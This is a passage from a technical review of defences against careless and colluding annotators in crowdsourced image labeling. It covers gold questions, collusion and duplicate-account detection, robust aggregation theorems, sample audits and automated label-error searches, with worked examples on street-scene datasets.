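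Liu and colleagues then tried the questions on 90 people and compared them with a common survey check that tells people which option to select. The gap in accuracy on ordinary questions between people who passed and people who failed was larger for the model-chosen gold questions than for the survey check, so the gold questions were the better guide to who was working carefully. One likely reason is that they looked like the rest of the task.

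Gold questions chosen because a model is certain of the answer cost little to produce, but they are easy. A model is likely to be certain about a pedestrian in daylight and unsure about a distant wheelchair half hidden by a parked car. If requesters rely on these easy questions, the gold set will contain few of the rare and difficult items that a targeted attacker is most likely to choose. When the model is confident but wrong, the gold answer will also be wrong, and honest annotators who answer correctly will fail the check.

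Liu and colleagues also prove that additional gold questions achieve less than standard statistics suggests when people adapt to the test. If annotators always worked equally hard, the uncertainty about who passes would shrink exponentially as the number of questions n grew. But an annotator who knows that the test is accurate can reduce effort until the expected score is just above the pass mark, where the outcome remains uncertain. The uncertainty then shrinks only in proportion to

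1 / √(n × log n).

At that rate, increasing the number of questions from 25 to 100 divides it by about 2.4. The proof concerns lazy annotators, but a malicious annotator who knows the pass mark can also adjust how many lies they tell so that they still pass.

### Visible gold

Visible gold shows workers the gold-standard answers, instead of keeping the checks secret, so that they can learn from them. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, an Amazon study, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk to draw boxes around every face in 140 photographs, each with one to 14 faces. After a gold image, workers saw the correct boxes beside their own, the IoU of each box and the number of faces they had missed. The researchers measured quality by average IoU, counting a missed face as zero.

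| Type of check | Average IoU |
|---|---|
| No visible gold | 73.7% |
| A fixed number of gold images at the start | 75.5% |
| One image in five throughout | 75.5% |
| Frequent at first, then one in twenty | 75.7% |
| The same, with a running score, bonuses and blocking | 79.3% |

Of the standard methods tested, only visible gold improved on the baseline; paying by the number of faces, splitting up the work and having workers correct one another did not. When gold images appeared only at the start, quality declined as people did more work, whereas regular checks kept it steady.

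In the most successful version, a worker who failed a gold image immediately got another, and three failures in a row could get the worker blocked, so some of the gain may come from removing poor workers rather than teaching the rest. Hettiachchi and colleagues also recruited from a pool of more than 8,000 people who had already qualified for box drawing, and they say this excluded anyone likely to spam on purpose. The study therefore measures how feedback affects people who are mostly willing to do the job properly.

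The same feedback shows a malicious annotator which image is gold and how the requester scores it. Hettiachchi and colleagues acknowledge that workers can easily flag these images for others. CVAT's guide gives a similar warning about immediate feedback, which tells annotators whether a batch has passed as soon as they finish it.

These scores also leave little room for stricter marking. Even in the best version, honest workers averaged 79.3%, while the pedestrian box with 15% cut off its height would score 85%. Missed faces lowered the workers' average, so the boxes they drew were better than 79.3% suggests. But a pass mark on the average score that most of these workers could meet would not catch an annotator who found every pedestrian and drew each box 15% too short.

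## Detecting colluding annotators, and what aggregation can guarantee

Gold questions test each annotator separately, whereas collusion detection looks for annotators whose answers are more alike than independent work would explain. Collusion detection can expose a crude group quickly, but it has trouble with annotators who lie about only a few items. There are also mathematical limits on what any method can infer from the answers alone.

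### Why shared mistakes give a group away

Two careful annotators agree on most items because both are right, so their agreement on correct labels is weak evidence of collusion. A rare mistake that both make is much stronger evidence. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the observation if the two collude, divided by its probability if they work independently.

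Suppose an honest annotator calls a wheelchair user a cyclist 5% of the time, and colluders always do. If two annotators make this mistake on the same image, the likelihood ratio is

1 / (0.05 × 0.05) = 400.

If both annotators label an ordinary image correctly, and honest annotators are right 95% of the time, the ratio is only 1 / (0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 1.1. About 58 shared correct answers carry as much weight as one shared mistake.

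A likelihood ratio of 400 from one shared mistake is not enough to accuse anyone, because colluding pairs are rare. A pool of 1,000 annotators contains 499,500 pairs, and if ten annotators collude, only 45 of those pairs are colluding. The probability that a given pair colludes is about 3.5% after one shared mistake, 94% after two, and above 99.9% after three.

These figures depend on the mistake being rare. If the wheelchair is distant and half hidden, honest annotators might get it wrong 40% of the time, which cuts the ratio to 6. After five such shared mistakes, the pair is still slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty.

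Honest annotators can also share rare mistakes because they consult the same AI model, so a detector that looks for shared mistakes could easily mistake them for colluders. *JABER* (2026), a paper on quality control when people and AI models label data together, cites studies that found substantial correlations between the errors of language models used as judges. Several correlated judgments can contain much less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Under a standard formula for averages, n judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, so five judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7.

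Shared mistakes are also hard to detect when few annotators label each item. With three votes per item, two colluders who give an image the same false label win the vote, so the requester records their label as correct and the honest annotator's as a mistake. With five votes, three honest annotators outvote the two colluders, and the requester can see the shared mistake.

A bigger obstacle is that colluders in a large pool hardly ever meet. The expected number of items that two particular annotators share, out of n items with redundancy k and N annotators, is

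n × k(k − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

The table applies this to the dataset of 20,000 images with 400 wheelchair users, three votes per image and random assignment.

| Annotators in the pool | Images each one labels | Wheelchair users each one labels | Images a pair shares | Wheelchair users a pair shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,200 | 24 | 49 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.002 |

In the team of 50, an annotator who labels all 24 wheelchair users as cyclists stands out even without an accomplice. In the pool of 1,000, each colluder gives about one false label and almost never gives it to the same object as an accomplice, so comparing pairs of annotators finds almost no shared false labels. A large pool therefore makes it harder for colluders to win votes, but also harder for the requester to find them.

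### Scoring disagreement and copying

Many simpler checks look for annotators who disagree with the majority. *Brexit Means Brexit* compared each worker's labels with the majority label of the other seven people who had read the same post. It removed the labels of anyone who matched the majority less than 25% of the time, and later admitted only workers who had given at least 20 labels and matched the majority at least 50% of the time. This works against people who label without reading, but an annotator who deliberately mislabels 2% of the items would easily be approved.

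*Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) penalizes annotators for disagreeing. When annotators disagree on an item with two possible answers, each answer carries a penalty of 1, split equally among the annotators who gave it. If one of five annotators dissents, the dissenter gets a penalty of 1 and the others get ¼ each. The method then averages each annotator's penalties over all the items they labeled. On five real datasets, removing up to ten annotators with the highest average penalties raised the accuracy of six aggregation methods by 9.8% on average.

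Splitting the penalty helps colluders. If two of five annotators lie, each liar gets a penalty of ½ and each honest annotator gets ⅓. If three lie, each liar gets ⅓ and each honest annotator gets ½. Jagabathula and colleagues acknowledge that this version can mistake every colluder for an honest worker. In a second version, the program assigns each side's whole penalty to one annotator on that side, spreading the penalties across annotators as evenly as possible.

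Other methods look for copying. KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen (2014), in *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing*, define collusion as sharing information or making joint decisions, against explicit or implicit rules, in a way that gives the group an unfair advantage. They compare it to students sharing answers in an exam. Such people want to save effort and don't mind whether the shared answer is right, so they copy on easy and hard items alike and leave a lot of evidence. Song, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks*, also look for collusion between pairs of workers. Their statistical model jointly estimates who colludes, how able each worker is and what the true labels are. Joint estimation makes sense because a shared answer is suspicious only if it is wrong, and determining whether it is wrong depends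 on which workers can be trusted.

### Finding duplicate accounts

One person with many accounts can collude without recruiting anyone. *Sybil Defense in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2017) studies an attacker whose automated accounts all give the same answer to each question. In its small example, three of the five workers are the attacker's accounts, and the requester takes the majority answer. An honest worker with six correct answers then gets credit for only two, while one of the attacker's accounts with one correct answer gets credit for six.

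Their detection system, SADU, first measures how similar each pair of workers is. It scores +1 for each matching answer and −1 for each mismatch, averages the scores, and multiplies the average by a reliability factor that depends on the number of shared questions n:

R = 2 / (1 + 1.3⁻ⁿ) − 1.

The factor is 0.13 for one shared question, 0.37 for three and 0.86 for ten, so a single chance match counts for little. The program then merges the most similar workers into groups, and stops when the remaining groups are about as different as honest workers and duplicates should be. It then uses ten gold questions to judge the groups. It treats a group as duplicates if the group's majority is right on fewer than 70% of the gold questions the group has answered. Judging groups takes fewer gold questions than judging workers individually, because the members' answers are pooled.

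Yuan and colleagues simulated 100 workers, 60 of them duplicates that departed from their shared answer 10% of the time. Each question had four options and received answers from five workers. Majority voting got about 25% of the questions right, no better than guessing. Removing the workers that SADU flagged raised this to between 70% and 100%, depending on how good the honest workers were. When honest workers were right only 70% of the time, SADU still found all the duplicates, and 91% of the workers it flagged were duplicates.

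The team also planted duplicates in three real sets of answers, about film reviews, word meanings and dog breeds. SADU again restored most of the lost accuracy, but it identified duplicates less reliably when they made up only 10% of the workers. A 10% share is more realistic than 60%, although duplicates at that level also did little damage to the final labels.

In a live test on the Chinese platform ChinaCrowds, twelve accounts answered 300 yes-or-no questions, and seven of the accounts belonged to one real attacker. SADU ran on the first 300 answers, which came from ten of the accounts. It flagged seven, of which six were duplicates paid into the same bank account. The seventh belonged to one of the four honest workers among the ten.

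Yuan and colleagues exclude strategic attackers from their scope, arguing that such attacks take a lot of manual labor and that analyzing answers cannot detect them, though other information such as user profiles might. A short calculation supports the claim about detection. If honest annotators answer a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time, and a group of liars answers falsely on 2% of the items and correctly on the rest, then two honest annotators agree on 90.5% of items, while an honest annotator and a liar agree on 93.2%. Because the liars agree with honest annotators more often than honest annotators agree with one another, SADU would put them all in one group, and that group would pass the gold questions.

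The claim about labor is less convincing for images. Someone who labels street scenes by hand already recognizes wheelchair users, and deliberately mislabeling them takes no more work than labeling them correctly.

The survey *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* describes a defence against strategic duplicate accounts. The defence assigns gold questions by a probabilistic rule that hides them from the attacker, and adds an online procedure to make up for a shortage of gold questions. According to the survey, the final labels stayed highly accurate even under a strategic attack. However, the gold questions still have to include the kind of object that a colluding group lies about.

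### Devices, payments and identity papers

Platforms can also use information other than the answers, by grouping accounts that share a bank account, an internet address or a device fingerprint (a set of technical details that distinguishes one phone or computer from another). This evidence doesn't depend on how often an attacker lies, so it can work against targeted attacks too. On ChinaCrowds, the shared bank account was much clearer proof than the similarity of the answers.

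But attackers can evade each of these checks. They can defeat fingerprinting by using a separate device for every account, and Yuan and colleagues note that an attacker can also change how accounts map to internet addresses. Identity checks are stronger in principle, but verified accounts are traded, so the person who labels may not be the person who passed the check.

Honest workers often share devices and IP addresses too. A couple may use one laptop, and everyone in an internet café or a training centre has the same IP address. In a pool of 1,000 accounts with 50 duplicates, a check that catches 90% of duplicates and wrongly flags 5% of honest accounts would flag 45 duplicates and about 48 honest workers. If the platform blocked all of them, more than half of the blocked accounts would belong to honest workers, who would lose their income.

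A requester can reduce this harm by requiring more evidence before acting. SADU, for example, leaves anyone with fewer than five answers unclassified. A platform could also avoid assigning the same image to accounts that look related, without accusing or dismissing anyone. If the accounts are duplicates, they can no longer combine their votes to outvote honest annotators, and if they belong to a family, nobody loses work.

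### Two worlds with the same answers

Better detection cannot overcome every kind of collusion. Suppose 100 annotators all label the same 400 images. Forty answer "wheelchair user" every time and 60 answer "cyclist". At least two situations fit these answers:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the images show | Wheelchair users | Cyclists |
| The 40 who answer "wheelchair user" | Honest | Malicious |
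| The 60 who answer "cyclist" | Malicious | Honest |

Any aggregation rule receives only the answers, which are identical in both worlds, so it must choose the same labels in both and be wrong in one of them. Assuming that most annotators are honest means choosing World 2. If World 1 is the true one, this assumption lets the attackers determine the labels.

Colluding annotators can add random mistakes to their answers so that they don't stand out by always agreeing, since honest annotators make scattered mistakes. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, describe a general way to imitate honest annotators. The malicious annotators behave like the honest ones but shuffle the items, so their answer for image 17 is one an honest annotator would give for some other image. The two groups then have the same accuracy, pattern of mistakes and level of internal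 agreement, each relative to its own version of the truth.

Only information from outside the crowd can break this symmetry. The requester can tell which world is real by looking at a few of the images, or by relying on a single annotator they know to be honest.

Colluders can succeed without being a majority of all annotators. Jagabathula and colleagues prove a limit on any two-class aggregation rule that has no information about who the annotators are. If at most k honest annotators in total have labeled any of the items in a set, then k colluders who can choose what to label have a strategy that, for some possible set of true labels, makes the rule get at least half of those items wrong.

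If three colluding accounts and the same three honest annotators label every image in a batch of 400, the colluders can spoil 200 of the images. The other 994 annotators in a pool of 1,000 can't prevent this, even if they are all honest, because they have no votes in the batch. Mixing annotators across batches greatly reduces the danger. When every image has three honest labels, Jagabathula and colleagues prove that k colluders can spoil at least some images under any assignment, but this minimum is only about k/6.

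### What the theorems assume and prove

If most annotators are honest, a requester can recover a lot, though each proof depends on particular assumptions. Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, consider questions with two answers. They assume at least n/2 + 2 of the n annotators are honest (52 out of 100, or seven out of ten). Each honest annotator must err less than half the time, independently of the others and with the same probability on every item. The rest can behave in any way, including colluding perfectly.

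Their method uses the rate at which pairs of annotators agree. If annotators j and k have error rates εⱼ and εₖ, the probability that they agree is

1 − εⱼ − εₖ + 2εⱼεₖ + 2cⱼₖ,

where the covariance cⱼₖ measures how far their mistakes tend to fall on the same items. It is zero for any pair with at least one honest annotator. Kleindessner and Awasthi prove that with n/2 + 2 honest annotators, only one set of error rates fits both the agreement rates and this condition. With exactly half, they give an example in which two different sets fit, and each set makes a different half of the crowd look honest.

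The theorem guarantees only an accurate estimate of each annotator's error rate, and even that takes a lot of data. The bound on the estimate's inaccuracy is proportional to the fourth root of the error in the measured agreement rates, and that error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of shared items. Halving the bound therefore takes 256 times as many shared items. The method may be more accurate in practice than the bound guarantees.

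The assumption of equal difficulty is also a problem for road images. Honest annotators all find a half-hidden pedestrian harder to label than one in plain view, so their mistakes tend to fall on the same items. This makes their covariances positive, so they look a little like colluders.

Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, allow more than two classes and don't require most pairs of annotators to share items. With two classes, they define the skill of an annotator with accuracy p as s = 2p − 1. If two honest annotators agree with probability A, then 2A − 1 equals the product of their skills, so dividing 2A − 1 by one annotator's skill gives an estimate of the other's. In each round, their algorithm estimates an annotator's skill this way from every annotator who shares items with them. It then discards the F highest and F lowest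 estimates, which removes absurd ones produced by malicious annotators, and averages the rest.

This method recovers the skill of every honest annotator if no annotator has more than F malicious partners and the network of shared items is dense enough. For random networks, Ma and Olshevsky show that the malicious share it can tolerate falls roughly as 1 / (2 log log n) as the number of annotators n grows, so no fixed share is safe for crowds of every size. The decline is slow, and the formula still gives about 16% for a crowd of 10 billion people.

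Ma and Olshevsky planted malicious workers in 17 real datasets, and their method had the lowest error on 16. On some of the larger datasets, it still worked when nearly half of the workers were malicious. Without an attack, other methods were sometimes more accurate, so a requester may give up a little accuracy for the protection.

Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, study how to combine a single set of yes-or-no reports when the requester has no history for estimating anyone's skill. They prove that if at most k reports are malicious, the best rule under one common measure of loss is a truncated mean, in which the requester drops the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest. With seven reports, four of them yes, and k = 2, this leaves two yeses and one no, so the rule gives yes a probability of 67%. The result holds only while the malicious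 share stays below a limit that depends on how informative the honest reports are.

In this setting, the loss that attackers cause depends on their share and not on the number of reports. Extra votes helped more in the earlier calculation for majority voting, where an attacker with 10% of the pool won 2.8% of targets with three votes and only 0.03% with eleven, because that calculation assumed that honest annotators made no mistakes. Guo and Kong let honest annotators' mistakes be correlated in the worst possible way, and extra votes help much less if honest annotators all tend to misread the same picture. When Guo and Kong allow a wider range of reports and correlations, even a small malicious group can do serious damage.

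### When most annotators are malicious

Steinhardt and colleagues prove that a requester who rates some items personally can identify high-quality items even when most workers are dishonest. Workers rate the quality of items, and the requester wants to find the best fraction β of them. A fraction α of the workers is reliable, meaning their ratings match the requester's on average and their errors are independent. All other workers can collude with full knowledge of how the reliable workers behave.

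Reliable workers roughly agree with one another, so they form one large group with similar ratings. If a fraction α of workers is reliable, there can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size, or four when α is 25%. The requester can identify the reliable group by comparing each group's ratings with a modest number of their own. In a large crowd, two workers rarely rate the same item, so the algorithm cannot compare them directly. It fills in the missing ratings by looking for a simple pattern that fits the whole table.

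The theorem guarantees, with 99% probability, a selection whose average quality is at most ε below that of the true best items. Up to constant factors, it needs

1 / (β α³ ε⁴) ratings from each worker and log(1 / (αβε)) / (β ε²) from the requester.

Surprisingly, neither number grows with the size of the crowd, but both can be very large. With α = 40%, β = 10% and ε = 10%, and with the unstated constants set to 1, each worker would have to rate about 1.6 million items and the requester about 5,500. Steinhardt and colleagues say the number for workers is probably higher than necessary. The theorem proves that useful results are possible even when most workers are dishonest, but it is a poor guide to how much work a real project would need.

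The method in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) requires less from the requester. It assumes that honest annotators follow the Dawid-Skene model and that malicious ones see the items but not the honest answers. Under these assumptions, the table of agreement rates among honest annotators has a simple mathematical structure, which the colluders' agreement with one another generally lacks. The method uses this difference to divide the crowd into two groups.

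The two worlds are symmetric, so the data cannot show which group is honest. Traganitis and Giannakis therefore either rely on one annotator whom the requester trusts or assume that the larger group is honest. With a trusted annotator, the method could in principle work even if most of the crowd is malicious, as long as there are more than K² honest annotators for K classes. That means at least 10 honest annotators for three classes and at least 101 for ten.

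Traganitis and Giannakis leave the theoretical analysis to future work, so the evidence is experimental. With one trusted annotator, their method beat the alternatives at most proportions of malicious annotators, both on simulated data and on six real datasets with planted attackers who falsified 50% or 90% of the items. In a simulation where attackers falsified fewer labels and made ordinary mistakes on the rest, much as a targeted attacker would, the program put everyone in one group and failed to detect the attack.

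### A guarantee for the average and a rare class

Most of these guarantees concern averages, either over items or over everything that an annotator labels. A targeted attacker can stay within such a guarantee and still mislabel an entire group. If a method guarantees an overall error rate of at most e, and a group makes up a share g of the items, the share of the group that could be wrong is e/g, up to a maximum of 100%. For the 400 wheelchair users among 20,000 images, this gives:

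| Guaranteed overall error | Wrong labels allowed | Wheelchair users that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 100% |
| 2% | 400 | 100% |
| 1% | 200 | 50% |
| 0.2% | 40 | 10% |

A guarantee of 98% accuracy sounds good, but it allows every wheelchair user to be labeled a cyclist.

The theorem by Steinhardt and colleagues doesn't protect small groups of images. If a requester uses it with ε = 5% to pick out the 10,000 stop signs in a dataset, the selection could include 500 images that aren't stop signs and leave out 500 stop signs, possibly all the ones with stickers. Making ε ten times smaller would reduce the possible loss to 50 signs, but it would multiply the number of ratings per worker by 10,000.

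Accurate estimates of error rates don't solve the problem either. Two colluders who lie about the same 2% of items have an error rate of 2%, so Kleindessner and Awasthi's method can estimate that rate perfectly and still rank them among the best annotators. One version of the method's final vote leaves out annotators whose mistakes coincide too often. But these colluders agree on 100% of items, and independent annotators with the same error rate would agree on 96%. Two annotators in a team of 50 share 49 items on average, and an independent pair has a 14% chance of agreeing on all 49, so perfect agreement on that many items would be weak evidence of collusion.

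Jagabathula and colleagues choose labels with their second penalty method and bound the number of wrong labels instead of the average, which is more useful against a small group of colluders. If 1,000 honest annotators make no mistakes and the penalties for 20,000 images are spread evenly among them, ten colluders who choose what to label can spoil at least 90 images but no more than 400. Even so, the upper limit happens to equal the number of wheelchair users.

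A requester can get a separate guarantee for each class by asking about one class at a time. In the theorem by Steinhardt and colleagues, the items to find could be the images that show a wheelchair user, so β = 2%. With ε = 10%, the selection would miss at most 40 of these 400 images. The number of ratings per worker is proportional to 1/β, so each worker would have to give five times as many ratings as for a class that makes up 10% of the images. The requester also has to name the class in advance, which is impossible for a subgroup that nobody has thought of.

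Random assignment protects subgroups even if nobody has identified them, because it doesn't depend on what the images show. If honest annotators are always right, colluders who make up 10% of a large pool win, on average, the same 2.8% of three-vote majorities in any group they target. The chance that they win the vote on more than 20 of the 400 wheelchair users is below 1%.

However, this protection relies on honest annotators being accurate on the group in question, not just on average. If they mistake 40% of distant wheelchair users for cyclists, a majority vote of three annotators is wrong on 35% of those images without an attack and on 44% with an attack.

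## Expert review, label audits and independent test labels

A reviewer the requester trusts can look at a picture again and catch a false label that the annotators' vote accepted. Checking every picture this way costs too much, so requesters recheck a sample, use software to pick out doubtful labels, or test the finished model on pictures that other people have labeled.

### What a random sample finds

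If attackers have corrupted 100 of 20,000 labels and an expert rechecks 200 chosen at random, each corrupted label has a 1% chance of being in the sample. The sample therefore has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing none of them.

| Labels rechecked | Chance of seeing a corrupted label | Corrupted labels seen, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (1%) | 63% | 1 |
| 590 (3%) | 95% | 3 |
| 1,000 (5%) | 99.4% | 5 |
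| 2,000 (10%) | over 99.9% | 10 |

At the review rates of 5% and 10% reported in the European interviews, the expert will almost certainly see some of the false labels. But correcting five of them leaves 95 in the dataset, so the review stops the attack only if the expert realises that the five are connected.

One bad label gives the expert almost no reason to suspect an attack. If honest mistakes account for 1% of the final labels, a sample of 200 contains at least one error 87% of the time without an attack and 95% of the time with an attack.

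An expert learns much more from the kind of error than from the number of errors. Suppose the 100 corrupted items are wheelchair users labeled "cyclist", the dataset contains 400 wheelchair users, and honest annotators make this mistake 5% of the time. A sample of 1,000 items then contains about one such error without an attack and nearly six with one. Finding five or more is about 190 times as likely with an attack as without one. But if only one dataset in a hundred is under attack, the probability of an attack after finding that many is only about 65%.

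Innocent errors can form a pattern too. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) had seven student volunteers recheck all 400,000 pages of a well-known set of scanned documents over about two years. They found 10.5% of the labels wrong. Of the pages wrongly labeled "letter" that they could assign to another class, 84% were memos, most likely because there was no written rule for telling the two classes apart. An expert who finds a pattern should check who gave the labels. Errors from across the whole pool of annotators suggest bad instructions, while errors from a few annotators who are otherwise accurate are more suspicious.

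A requester might hope to do better by rechecking the same number of labels from each class. The difficulty is that the requester knows only the recorded class, so the false labels sit among the cyclists and rechecking the "wheelchair users" finds nothing. With ten classes and 20 checks in each, the result depends on how many images carry the label "cyclist":

| Images labeled "cyclist", including 100 false ones | Chance that 20 checks find a false one |
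|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88% |
| 2,000 | 64% |
| 4,000 | 40% |

Sampling by class beats plain random sampling only if the false labels are in a smaller class than average. An attacker can remove this advantage by moving the targets into a large class.

Dividing the images by an independent model's predictions works better. If the model identified all 400 wheelchair users regardless of their labels, checking 20 of them would turn up at least one false label 99.7% of the time.

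### How software searches for wrong labels

A common automatic search for label errors trains a model on four fifths of the data and uses it to predict the labels of the remaining fifth. It repeats this until every image has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. Labels that received a low predicted probability go to a reviewer.

Confident learning, the best-known version, sets a threshold for each class. The threshold for "cyclist" is the average "cyclist" probability that the model gives to images labeled "cyclist". The program then looks for images whose probability for a different class exceeds that class's threshold (*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, 2025). An image labeled "pedestrian" counts as a probable mislabeled cyclist if its "cyclist" probability exceeds the "cyclist" threshold. The counts for all pairs of classes give an estimate of how many labels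 are wrong.

Confident learning works well on random errors and ordinary human mistakes. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), it ranked a wrong CIFAR-10 label as more suspicious than a correct one 97% to nearly 100% of the time, and its estimates of the error rate were 70% to 101% of the true rate. However, *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) reports that the method misses many errors to avoid false alarms, particularly when wrong labels have already degraded the model.

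A search for errors in box labels can use the detector's loss, the penalty for disagreeing with a label during training. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (Schubert, Kahl and colleagues, 2023) adds up the penalties for class and position. The total is high when the detector confidently detects an object where nobody has drawn a box, which suggests a missing box. It is also high when the detector predicts background inside a drawn box, a different class, or edges far from the drawn ones.

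They tested this on street scenes from BDD100k, an American driving dataset, after corrupting 20% of the labels at random. They scored the search by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged labels that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong labels that are flagged). F1 was 57 out of 100 when the detector had trained on the original labels, and 36 when the training labels contained the same kinds of error. A requester who suspects an attack is usually in the second situation.

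### Results on real driving data

Penquitt and colleagues compared several ways of searching for label errors, using the real errors they had found by relabeling KITTI and Cityscapes. Most of the searches started from Grounding DINO, a large detector that finds objects from a written description, but the loss method needs a different type of detector.

| Search | KITTI: precision | KITTI: recall | Cityscapes: precision | Cityscapes: recall |
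|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every detection without a matching label | 2% | 100% | 2% | nearly 100% |
| Review the most confident of these | 57% | 62% | 28% | 44% |
| ObjectLab | 41% | 34% | 24% | 39% |
| MetaDetect | 51% | 16% | 24% | 34% |
| Loss | 21% | 25% | 19% | 41% |

Using the detector's confidence alone worked better than the three specialised methods. But for every 100 errors in Cityscapes, a reviewer would check about 156 flagged boxes and find 44 of the errors. These results are best cases, because Penquitt and colleagues used the correct answers to choose each method's cut-off.

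Nearly all the errors were missing or misplaced boxes. Wrong classes made up only about 3% of the errors in KITTI and 1% in Cityscapes, so the table gives little idea of how well the searches would find flipped labels. The detector's own false detections also produce false alarms, according to *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025).

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, looked at pedestrians in about 1,500 KITTI images. In the original labels, 330 pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall were missing or badly misplaced. Even at the lowest cut-off, one detector found 186 of these errors and another found 260. When the researchers included smaller people, up to 66% of the errors went undetected. They counted a box as misplaced only if its IoU with the new box was below 0.5, so a pedestrian box with its height cut by 15% would have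 passed as correct.

They also tested crowd review of the candidates. The cheapest procedure asked 11 people whether a box contained a pedestrian, and it introduced more errors than it removed. Asking separately whether the object was human and what it was doing gave better results but took at least 50% longer. Sending flagged labels back to the same pool also gives malicious annotators another vote on them.

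### When the searching model learns the lie

A search of this kind assumes that the model disagrees with the false labels. The earlier example of a group of images that look alike to the network shows when it will. If a share r of the group has the same false label, the model learns to give that label a probability of r. Its penalty is then −ln r on a false label and −ln(1 − r) on a correct one. With ten classes, the penalties are:

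| Wrong labels in the group | Correct label | False label, errors spread over nine classes | False label, errors all the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 5.19 | 3.00 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 3.81 | 1.61 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 2.89 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 1.61 | 2.42 | 0.22 |

A search for label errors can find scattered errors even when most of the labels are wrong. Schubert and colleagues prove a version of this for random flips, which holds for error rates up to almost 90% with ten classes. Consistent errors are harder to find at every error rate, and once they make up more than half of a group, the search flags the correct labels instead.

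Confident learning works somewhat better if the attacked group is its own class. Suppose attackers relabel half of the wheelchair users as "cyclist", and the model gives all 400 images a probability of about 50% for each label. The threshold for "wheelchair user" is an average over images like these, so it also drops to about 50%, and the program flags roughly half of the false labels. If attackers instead relabel half of the stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs, the thousands of ordinary stop signs keep the threshold for "stop sign" high. The stickered signs don't reach it, so the program misses the false labels.

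Larson and Leach's documents show that the search can perform badly on real errors that all go in the same direction. They applied confident learning to the 40,000 test pages with 11 different models. It estimated that 2% to 6% of the labels were wrong, but the true figure, counting doubtful cases, was 11.8%. It flagged only 11% to 23% of the wrong labels, and the most accurate model found the fewest. Many of the wrongly labeled pages fitted no class, but the method did hardly better on those that had a clear correct class.

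For example, the test set contains 54 copies of a page saying that an image is not available, 43 of them labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified every copy as an advertisement. A search based on any of these classifiers could therefore flag only the 11 copies with a different label.

The remedy is to search for false labels with a model that was not trained on the suspect labels. Dey and Islam tested this by comparing each image's label with those of the most similar images, changing only the network used to measure similarity. In the dog attack, a network trained on the flipped labels ranked a false label as more suspect than a correct one 55% of the time, barely better than chance. With DINOv2, a public vision network trained on unlabeled images, this rose to 97%. Their best audit, which compares each image with the average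 of its class, removed 90% of the false labels in the truck attack, along with only 69 correctly labeled images.

A method that ranks labels better overall can be worse at stopping an attack. Confident learning with DINOv2 ranked the labels in the dog attack slightly better overall than Dey and Islam's own audit. But when they removed the same number of images with each method and retrained, the attack succeeded 67% of the time after confident learning and 26% after their audit.

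An attacker who knows the audit can also choose flips that it will miss. Against such an attacker, the best audit found only 1.4% of the false labels. The cruder comparison with similar images found 58.5% of the same labels, and an attacker trying to evade that comparison could flip only five labels instead of 579. DINOv2 already recognises the kinds of picture in CIFAR-10 very well. Dey and Islam warn that the method may fail on images unlike those it was trained on, and they did not test street scenes.

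### When a model labels first

Large vision models now propose many labels before a person sees the image, as in the driving datasets described earlier. Annotators can't influence these proposals, so the proposals provide a separate check on their labels. But requesters use these models to save money, so they may have only one person confirm or change each proposal. An attacker who controls 10% of the annotators then decides 10% of the target labels, compared with 2.8% under a majority vote of three annotators.

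The requester can close most of this gap cheaply, because a malicious annotator has to overrule the model whenever it is right. Suppose that the model makes the mistake the attacker wants on 10% of the targets, and that honest annotators make none. Every overruled proposal goes to another annotator, who either confirms the change or restores the proposal. The attacker then wins

0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 2.8%

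of the targets. This is the same as with three human votes, although most images need only one person.

The calculation depends on honest annotators correcting the model's mistakes. If they accept half of those mistakes, 6.9% of the target labels end up wrong, compared with 5% without an attacker.

How readily people accept a suggested label varies. Penquitt and colleagues showed annotators a suggested class for each object and had a smaller group label some of the same objects without one. Suggesting a class raised its share of the answers by 17 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO and by 6 points in Cityscapes, but had no such effect in KITTI. The suggestions came from people who had marked the objects earlier, so this is indirect evidence about machine proposals. The results also show that a malicious annotator early in the labeling process can sway honest annotators who work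 later.

The second check also fails if the model that proposes labels was trained on labels from the same crowd. If an honest annotator accepts a false label from that model, no other annotator reviews it, because nobody overruled the proposal.

### Why other people should label the test set

False test labels can hide the damage to a corrupted model and make a sound model look worse. Suppose a test set of 5,000 images includes 100 wheelchair users, and the group that corrupted the training data has also mislabeled 90 of them as "cyclist". A corrupted model that classifies all 100 as cyclists matches 90 of the labels. A sound model that classifies 85 correctly and the rest as pedestrians matches only about nine. If the models perform equally well on the other images, the sound model scores 1.6 points lower overall, and the requester may discard it.

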